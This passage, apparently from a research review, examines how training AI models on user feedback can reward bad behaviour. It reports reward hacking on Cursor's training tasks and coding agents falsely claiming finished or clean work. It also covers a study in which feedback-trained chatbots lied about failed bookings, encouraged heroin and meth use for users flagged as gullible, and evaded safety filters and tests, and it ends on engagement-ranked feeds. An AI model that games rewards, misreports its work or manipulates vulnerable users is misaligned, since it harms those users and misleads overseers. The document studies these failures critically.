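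Cursor's own work partly supports this argument. To train a later version, the company deleted features from working codebases and asked the model to restore them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. A user who wants a new feature usually has no existing copy of the solution, so live training removes some opportunities for this kind of cheating.

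Unforgiving users did not close either loophole in live training by themselves. Monitoring caught the decline in editing, and whatever annoyance users felt had evidently not been enough to stop it. Broken tool calls went unpunished because Cursor had thrown away the relevant examples. In both cases, engineers had to find the problem and change how the pipeline treated it. They had to do the same for the simulated tasks, where automated monitoring tools found the cheating, so the contrast between the two kinds of training is smaller than the company suggests.

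The researchers also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition". That is true, but the dispute is about whether the reward does capture it. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A user can easily tell in that time that a program won't start, but may take weeks to discover a security hole or a calculation that goes wrong in leap years.

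Cursor expects agents to work longer in the background, and users to give less frequent but clearer feedback on finished work as a result. This could help, since a finished feature is easier to judge than a single edit. But users will see less of how the agent did the work, which makes it easier for the agent to leave things out.

Cursor's claim therefore seems right for failures that users notice quickly and that the pipeline counts. To test it more widely, the company could have engineers check random samples of kept edits from successive versions for bugs. If bugs per edit fell as fast as complaints, that would be good evidence that users were hard to fool. The published results don't include such a test.

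### Agents that wrongly report success

Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents give a false account of their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions in SWE-chat against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. The sessions came from developers who publish their logs, and the count includes overconfident claims that may have turned out to be true.

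The researchers also examined 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing a lot of real work. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying "Checked 236 files" and "No fixes applied", then reported "All clean". The checker could print that line even when it had found errors, and a later check did find one. This closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that suppresses error messages.

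Even a reader with the full record can miss such claims. When given each report and the record of the preceding work, and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, GPT-6 Astra found about 60% of them. A busy developer who reads only the report will presumably notice fewer.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models long but feasible reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of 100 files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review 53% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27% of the time and admitted it 20% of the time. The share of misleading reports, counting both false claims and omissions, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%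 of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

The researchers made these jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. They do show that relying on what agents admit would be misleading. In another experiment with six of the models, requiring them to delegate parts of the job to other agents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The published percentages imply that the number of reviews in which the agent admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12. Someone who counted only admissions would conclude that the problem had shrunk by 82%, when it had shrunk by 43%.

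It isn't clear whether false reports are becoming more common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, they made up 23% of the problems that developers objected to, and this share grew over time even as the overall rate of problems fell. But when the researchers analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group. False reports were more common on the command line, which accounted for a larger share of later sessions, so part of the overall trend may reflect a shift towards command-line use.

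#### Whether user feedback is a cause

None of these studies shows that training on user feedback causes false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* suggests that rewards may favour working code and confident statements of completion over honest reporting, and Yang and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for others to test. Smyth and colleagues say they didn't test whether training pressure was responsible.

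In the most direct statement from a developer, reported by Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to a different source, graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading accounts of 94% of their incomplete reviews. Either the effect of that training didn't carry over to long reviewing jobs, or something else in training counteracted it.

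False reports could also arise when no grader is fooled. If the training tasks are easy enough that a model always does what it says it has done, the reward never distinguishes between doing the work and reporting it as done. The difference appears only when a task is long enough that the work takes substantial effort.

User feedback might reduce false reports, because people dislike being misled. In Yang and colleagues' cases, 40% of developers' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. The median case took three further messages from the developer to resolve. Training on those reactions would penalise only the false reports that developers catch, so those that remain might be harder to catch.

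To find out whether training on users' reactions makes an agent misreport its failures, a company could train one copy of the agent on those reactions and an otherwise identical copy without them, then compare each copy's reports with the records of its work. Nobody has published such a comparison for a deployed agent. The nearest evidence comes from simulated users, where a booking assistant trained on their feedback learned to lie about errors.

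## Manipulation of the users who reward it

That booking assistant comes from a 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues. They trained small open models on simulated users' ratings, and the models learned to lie about failed bookings and encourage addictions. One model learned to behave this way only with the few users who rewarded it. Most of the work used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which was small even then, so the experiment is better evidence of what such training rewards than of how current assistants behave.

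### Four settings and their simulated users

In the therapy setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, violence or drug use, and wants to give in to it. In the booking setting, a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket, but the booking tool always returns an error that only the assistant can see. In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking or skip a prescribed medicine. In the politics setting, the user asks for the assistant's opinion in words that reveal their own, which may be liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so no situation repeated within a training run.

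Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions specified what the user liked and disliked. In the conversations about overspending, the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and in the booking setting, the user disliked errors. In the advice setting, a model also estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the harmful action. Users who went ahead reported enjoying it, which tended to raise their later ratings.

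In each round of training, the current model talked to these users for one or two turns. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on both with KTO, which needs only good and bad labels, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

### What the models learned

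| Setting | Average rating before training | Average rating after training | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encouraging the harmful habit |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 | Hiding the error |
| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 | Leaving out the risks |
| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agreeing with extreme views |

In the therapy setting, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of stealing medication from work to sell, the model praised the plan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In the advice setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much.

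The booking assistant usually hid errors by claiming that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been trained for safety and behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The training only reinforced whichever of the model's own varied answers users had rated highest, without giving it harmful answers to imitate, and this was enough to change its behavior substantially. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. An alternative method that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly.

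Some of the learned behavior carried over to other settings. The model trained on the advice conversations also lied about bookings, which raised its average booking rating from 2.91 to 7.68. The model trained in the therapy setting scored 9.56 on politics, almost as high as the one trained on politics. But the model trained on bookings became no better at pleasing the therapy users, so learning to deceive in one setting did not always make a model more manipulative in others.

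### Different answers for different users

Not everyone who talks to a therapist wants encouragement to relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that validated their harmful plans, and the others to answers that challenged those plans. A short profile, standing in for an assistant's memory, described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the others as independent.

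Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently. In one demonstration, a restaurant owner called Mateo says he has been shouting at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When his profile describes him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model offers to help him do so. When the profile describes him as believing the chatbot is infallible, the model tells him to shout more often. The two conversations are otherwise identical up to the model's reply.

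The average ratings show why this pays.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained on a mix with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a model that validated everyone would average only about 1.6, far below the untrained model's 6.7. The majority's ratings would therefore protect the minority if the model had to treat everyone alike. But because the model can read the profile before it answers, it earns the highest average reward by giving each kind of user whatever that kind rewards. The third model's overall average is 7.1.

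The model doesn't need to be certain who is gameable. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see. If the first two rows of the table stand for candid and validating answers, validation earns more when

8.61q + 1.42(1 − q) > 4.30q + 6.79(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 55%. How strong a clue the model needs depends on how common gameable users are. If half of all users are gameable, a trait that is 1.25 times as common among them as among other users is enough. If 2% are, the trait has to be about 61 times as common.

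The profiles in the main experiment were distinct enough for the model to tell gameable users from the others. Williams and colleagues also tried subtler clues, in tests where half the users were gameable. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users faster with this arbitrary clue than with the original profiles, perhaps because a profile that calls someone gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the model had to tell them apart from their next reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. These tests show that an arbitrary or subtle clue can be enough when gameable users are common. It may not be enough when they are rare, and the researchers expect the results to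 depend on the proportion.

In a post about the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training data mentions the city. This is a serious concern for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, since one in 10,000 would still be tens of thousands of people. But more data only helps a model find a reliable clue to who is gameable, and acting on an unreliable clue still wouldn't increase its reward. If one user in 10,000 is gameable, the clue would have to be over 12,000 times as common among gameable users as among others for manipulation to increase reward. A favourite colour wouldn't come close to that ratio, though a stored note that someone treats the assistant's word as absolute truth might.

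A company that looked at averages would see little of this. The model trained on the mix scored 2.2 points higher than the original among gameable users, which raised the overall average by only 0.04. Other users' ratings rose by 0.35, which contributed about eight times as much. Most users liked the new model slightly better, so the company would have reason to be pleased. If its staff read 100 random conversations, they would find two with gameable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

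Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person judging its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll warned that any information a model has about particular people lets it exploit their individual weaknesses. The preprint by Williams and colleagues compares the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. Here the trigger is a user's profile. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but ordinary feedback is enough to create this one, so users could in principle create a backdoor that works against them without realising it.

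### Why safety data and filtering fell short

The researchers first tried mixing safety data from two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers into every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings, but didn't help much even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. A model whose behaviour depends on context can presumably learn to answer the safety prompts well and still give gameable users what they reward.

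They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and veto those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, so that a thumbs-up could not reinforce them. They tried basing the veto on a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, with the cut-off set at roughly the level of harm the untrained model already caused in the therapy setting. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples. These methods often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and combining two of the more promising ones helped little more.

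In the therapy and politics settings, the judge was good at recognising harm, but the model learned harmful behaviour anyway. By the end of therapy training, the judge was vetoing almost every conversation. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from the conversations that passed. Suppose "I'm not here to judge you" passes the filter and gets a higher rating than a recommendation to see a doctor. Training then makes the model more permissive, and it may become more permissive than any example it has seen. If they are right, removing every harmful answer from the training data may not be enough. A developer would also have to make sure slightly worse answers don't consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones.

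The same judge could block most of these answers before users saw them, but a therapy assistant with almost all of its answers blocked wouldn't be much use.

In the booking setting, the judge missed some of the harm, even though it had access to the error messages and the researchers had told it that users couldn't see them and that hiding an error was deceptive. It did catch false claims that bookings had succeeded, so the model stopped making them and learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. Carroll called this a game of "whack a mole", because the ratings still reward concealment after the developer has removed one form of it.

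The set-up made this trick easy to learn. Many users voiced a doubt that the assistant could pick up on, and some error messages included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, so the assistant was partly following instructions when it changed the subject. It might not have learned the trick so readily if it had been clearly instructed to report every failure. Still, with the filter in place, the assistant gave advice that users might never question instead of telling a lie they would discover at the door.

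### Unchanged test scores and reassuring reasons

Williams and colleagues also checked whether standard tests would have revealed the change. They used two sycophancy tests from a 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when users suggest an answer. The other measures how much its feedback on a piece of work shifts when users say they like it, dislike it or wrote it. A third test measures the share of unfinished sentences that the model completes with toxic text at least once in 25 tries. Lower scores are better on all three.

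| Model | Shift in accuracy | Shift in feedback | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests were of some use. The quiz score rose by half or more for the politics model and for the therapy model trained only on gameable users, so a careful developer might have investigated those two. But the model trained with 2% gameable users scored slightly better than the original. The model trained with safety data beat the original on all three tests and had the best score of any model on two of them, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the safety data had worked. That model still encouraged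 harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

The test questions don't include a user profile, so nothing in them triggers the targeted behaviour. When a reader of their post asked what would happen if the tests included the traits of gameable users, Williams and colleagues guessed that the scores would be much worse. They also thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly on every user's stored memory, and that this would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour but not all of it.

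Reading the model's reasoning may not be a better check. When the researchers prompted a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to write down its goals and reasons privately before answering, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. For a man three days off methamphetamine who worried about staying awake at work, the model wrote a plan to help him keep his job by encouraging him to take the drug, and to avoid mentioning the consequences. When the same man's profile listed different character traits, it wrote a plan to challenge his belief that he needed the drug.

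In a more extreme case, the profile said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. Only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding reasons for conclusions they already favour. The training rewarded only answers and never involved written reasoning, so the ratings didn't shape these justifications directly.

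The model's written justifications may not reflect the process that produced its answers. The model was also instructed to keep asking why it had each goal, which may have encouraged elaborate explanations. In a few cases, it wrote that it intended to exploit the user's vulnerability. But a company that searched only for openly malicious plans would miss most of the harmful conversations, because the reasoning in them sounds kind.

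### Objections to the experiment

The researchers instructed simulated users to reward harm, so the harmful behavior of a model trained to please them is weak evidence that real assistants behave this way. The experiment is more informative about what happens once such feedback exists. The model targeted a minority of users and replaced lies with nudges without being told to do either, and the researchers were surprised by how poorly the filter worked.

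Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users need to resemble the simulated ones, whether because they like validation or because they want to encourage harm. There is some support for this from Claude users, who gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices. But the simulated gameable users were perfectly consistent. A real person might be grateful for encouragement one day and angry about it the next, which would make it harder for a model to learn whom to target.

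The researchers didn't test real users, because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite instead the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made a model better at persuading paid annotators that wrong answers were right. They argue that this result probably understates the problem, because annotators should be harder to game than users. This is reasonable for deception in general, but the experiment provides no evidence about targeting, since the model had no information about the annotators.

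More recent evidence suggests that real people don't reliably penalise manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. (If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen it, a fivefold rise in the odds means 56%.) This suggests that ratings wouldn't stop manipulation, but it isn't evidence that training on ratings produces it, because the researchers supplied the objective.

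The same paper cites a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues, which found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged most of the harm by reading transcripts, so its scores don't measure how many real users would have followed the advice.

The settings are also contrived, as the researchers acknowledge. Real booking tools usually work, and harmful choices don't always feel good. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible circumstances, not to estimate how often it would. A tool that fails only sometimes may be enough for it to emerge, because the assistant can detect when a booking has failed and could learn to lie only then. But a real user who arrives at the restaurant and finds no table will complain. If the company linked that complaint to the earlier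 conversation, the assistant would receive a lower reward for the lie than for an honest apology.

Finally, most of the simulated conversations were very short. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models were no more harmful than before. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, since a model with more turns can learn more about the user and steer them gradually. But longer conversations also give users more time to discover a deception, so the outcome may depend on whether they rate the assistant before or after they find out.

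### Memory and personalisation

In the main experiment, the model needed a profile to know whom to target. Many assistants now keep something similar, and OpenAI said that memory had made GPT-4o more sycophantic in some cases. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested for this effect using real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from these conversations. A language model checked whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by the user.

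Overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini when the models were given a memory profile summarizing the conversations. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile, but a 25% increase with the full conversations. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, so memory doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable.

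Part of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the user. Artificial conversations, not drawn from any participant, increased agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Political explanations gave clearer evidence that models adapt to individuals. Jain and colleagues found that these explanations reflected participants' views more closely only when the model could infer those views accurately, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred them with at least rough accuracy for 45% of participants, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%.

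The way an assistant stores information also seems to affect sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models given stored memories were sycophantic 2.38 times as often on science questions as models given the chat history, and 1.55 times as often on moral questions. The researchers suspected that extracting memories discards useful context. Sycophancy fell when they replaced the memories with summaries of the chats, but it didn't consistently depend on how short the summaries were. The choice of what to keep may therefore matter more than the amount. For example, a list of facts about a user might include their opinions but omit that the assistant disagreed.

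Personalisation may affect tone more than judgement, though the evidence on judgement is mixed. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Seven used significantly more validating language when they had information about the user, but personalisation didn't systematically change whom they blamed. Jain and colleagues, however, found that some models did become less willing to point out wrongdoing.

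Memory also makes new kinds of sycophancy possible. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with long-term memory, includes cases in which users refer to something they never told the assistant. An agreeable assistant may claim to remember it.

These studies compare models with and without information about the user. They don't show whether training on user feedback made the models more responsive to that information, as Williams and colleagues' result would predict. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives a model the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with the profile of a very different person. A company could test the prediction directly by running all three versions before and after training on its users' ratings. If the training had taught the model to target particular users, the gap between the answers for the two profiles would widen, even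 if the average answer stayed the same.

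## Lessons from engagement-ranked feeds and companion chatbots

Social media companies optimised for individual users' reactions long before ChatGPT existed. Their feeds show what can happen when a company pursues clicks, viewing time or comments for years, and what happens when it changes the target. Companion chatbots, which people use for companionship or entertainment, provide similar evidence from chat. One company selected its chatbots' replies to keep users talking and published the results.

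### How a feed chooses what to show

A feed has far more posts available than anyone will read. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, and the platform combines the predictions into a score such as

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The user sees the highest-scoring posts first. The company chooses the weights in the score, which can also include predicted amounts, such as minutes watched. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

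The choice of target can reverse a ranking. Suppose 20% of users click on a video with a misleading thumbnail and watch it for 10 seconds on average, while 5% click on a video with an honest thumbnail and watch it for 10 minutes on average. The misleading video ranks higher by click rate, but the honest one ranks higher by expected viewing time, with an average of 30 seconds per user shown the video compared with 2 seconds.

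### YouTube's move to watch time

In 2011, YouTube's engineers were using machine learning to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but Business Insider reports that users often moved from one video to the next without finishing any. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the system to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped past it.

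In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, counting both the recommended video and whatever the viewer watched afterwards. Views immediately fell by 20%, but total viewing time rose. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and noted that it also created more opportunities for revenue.

YouTube later qualified the first of these claims. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The company now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings other viewers would give. YouTube keeps some of the real ratings out of the model's training data to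 check the predictions.

Ratings can't measure whether a video is true, and Goodrow acknowledges that people may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore also uses trained evaluators, whose judgements can override viewers' reactions. Claude's users likewise gave above-average approval to conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

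The extent of the harm from optimizing for watch time is less clear. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed it for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow replies that "borderline" videos, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, are no more engaging than others on average, and that viewing time rose by 0.5% when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. But a recommender selects videos for each viewer, and borderline videos may still be unusually engaging for some viewers. When YouTube began to demote these videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations rather than subscriptions fell by 70%.

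That still doesn't show that the recommendations made anyone's views more extreme. Brookings points out that individual cases of radicalisation can't establish how common it is or what causes it. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

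The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. To measure "meaningful social interactions", Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then adjusted these points for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, an argument with ten significant comments scored as many points as 300 likes.

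The change worked on most of the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. However, a count of comments includes arguments as well as friendly conversations. A BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", attracted 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

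Publishers and politicians aren't neutral witnesses, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. But Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and in repeated surveys in summer 2018 many users said their feeds had got worse. A company spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook. That is a fair reply to the claim that the ranking caused those divisions, but it doesn't address whether the ranking made the feed angrier.

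Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it more widely if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. Facebook was therefore judging the fix by the faulty measure that the fix was meant to correct. OpenAI would have had the same problem if it had required a less sycophantic GPT-4o to win an A/B test on thumbs-up ratings.

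Facebook's experience is an example of adversarial Goodhart, in which other parties game the metric. Publishers and political parties learned what the ranking rewarded and produced more of it.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feeds. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order, rather than as feeds, and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

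The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with showing the newest tweets, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
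| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by engagement ranking overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the unranked feed. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. For chat, this suggests that asking people what they want, instead of watching what they do, may reduce provocation without reducing one-sidedness, so a sycophantic assistant could do well on such a survey.

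That part of the study was exploratory, and 20 tweets is a small pool for building a feed. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider tweets they might normally have scrolled past. The study measured immediate reactions, which may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other side over periods of up to three months. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a larger trial by Twitter and academic collaborators, with about two million users. It reports that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, but that there was no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

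### When more use means less value

A platform's designers can misread its users even if they sincerely want to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such designers to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p and takes it immediately. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability q, and while interested it gets an average value v from each item. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the person could have been doing instead. If the person visits at all, then

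average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the person wanted. The second covers the items that the impulsive self adds after the considered self wants to stop. These items make the session longer but only waste time.

Suppose W is 1 and a platform finds three ways to lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14.

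| Content | v | q | p | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Padded | 1.25 | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 3.5 |

Engagement can rise whether or not users benefit, and the platform sees the same increase either way. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in their model, if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best content available, it must either be harder to put down or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant could do the same by spreading a simple answer over five messages.

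If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.83, where they average 15 items and welfare is zero. Beyond that, a visit is worse than not visiting, so the considered self stays away and use drops abruptly to zero. A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until users deleted their accounts.

People use considered judgment to decide whether to visit, so return visits carry information that session length lacks. This is a reason to count how often users come back, as OpenAI did. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths, and how much time they would like to spend. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down.

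However, the model assumes that a person's considered self can accurately judge what a visit is worth. Someone whose assistant has praised a bad business plan may think carefully about whether to return and decide that the advice was excellent. Sycophancy can therefore mislead the considered self, which the model relies on to correct the impulsive self.

### Changing what users like

People's preferences are also fixed in that model. But a recommender could improve its score by making its users easier to please or predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system would discover this strategy, even if its designers intended it only to make better predictions.

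Researchers built a simulated news site on which showing an article increased a user's interest in its subject, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender learned to predict clicks one at a time, with no reward for planning ahead. In some runs, the researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. This selection improved accuracy, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

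The researchers built the shifting interests into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how easily real people change. It does show that a system with no foresight can come to exploit such changes if an outside process selects for results. A company also selects for results when it runs several versions of an assistant for weeks and keeps the one with the best ratings, and some of the improvement could come from how each version has changed its users.

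In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested two recommenders on simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that the available content would satisfy. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and the other planned ahead to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers scored the chosen items by users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

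| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with correction | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looked best by the usual measure, but its users eventually chose items to which they would originally have given a slightly negative value. The corrected version also earned reward for items that suited users' original and undisturbed preferences. It got about 30% less engagement than the long-term recommender, a loss that a company might not consider small.

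Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that this is not true of every real setting. Preferences can also change for good reasons. A person who discovers jazz through a recommender has not necessarily been harmed, and a system that always served their original tastes would be dull.

Most published methods for training chat models on feedback reward a single answer or a short conversation. This is similar to how the short-term recommender was trained, and it rewards a model less for changing people gradually. But even the short-term recommender shifted its users' preferences somewhat. Training on long-term use could also reinforce changes like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found among users of a sycophantic assistant, who were more inclined to ask AI for advice.

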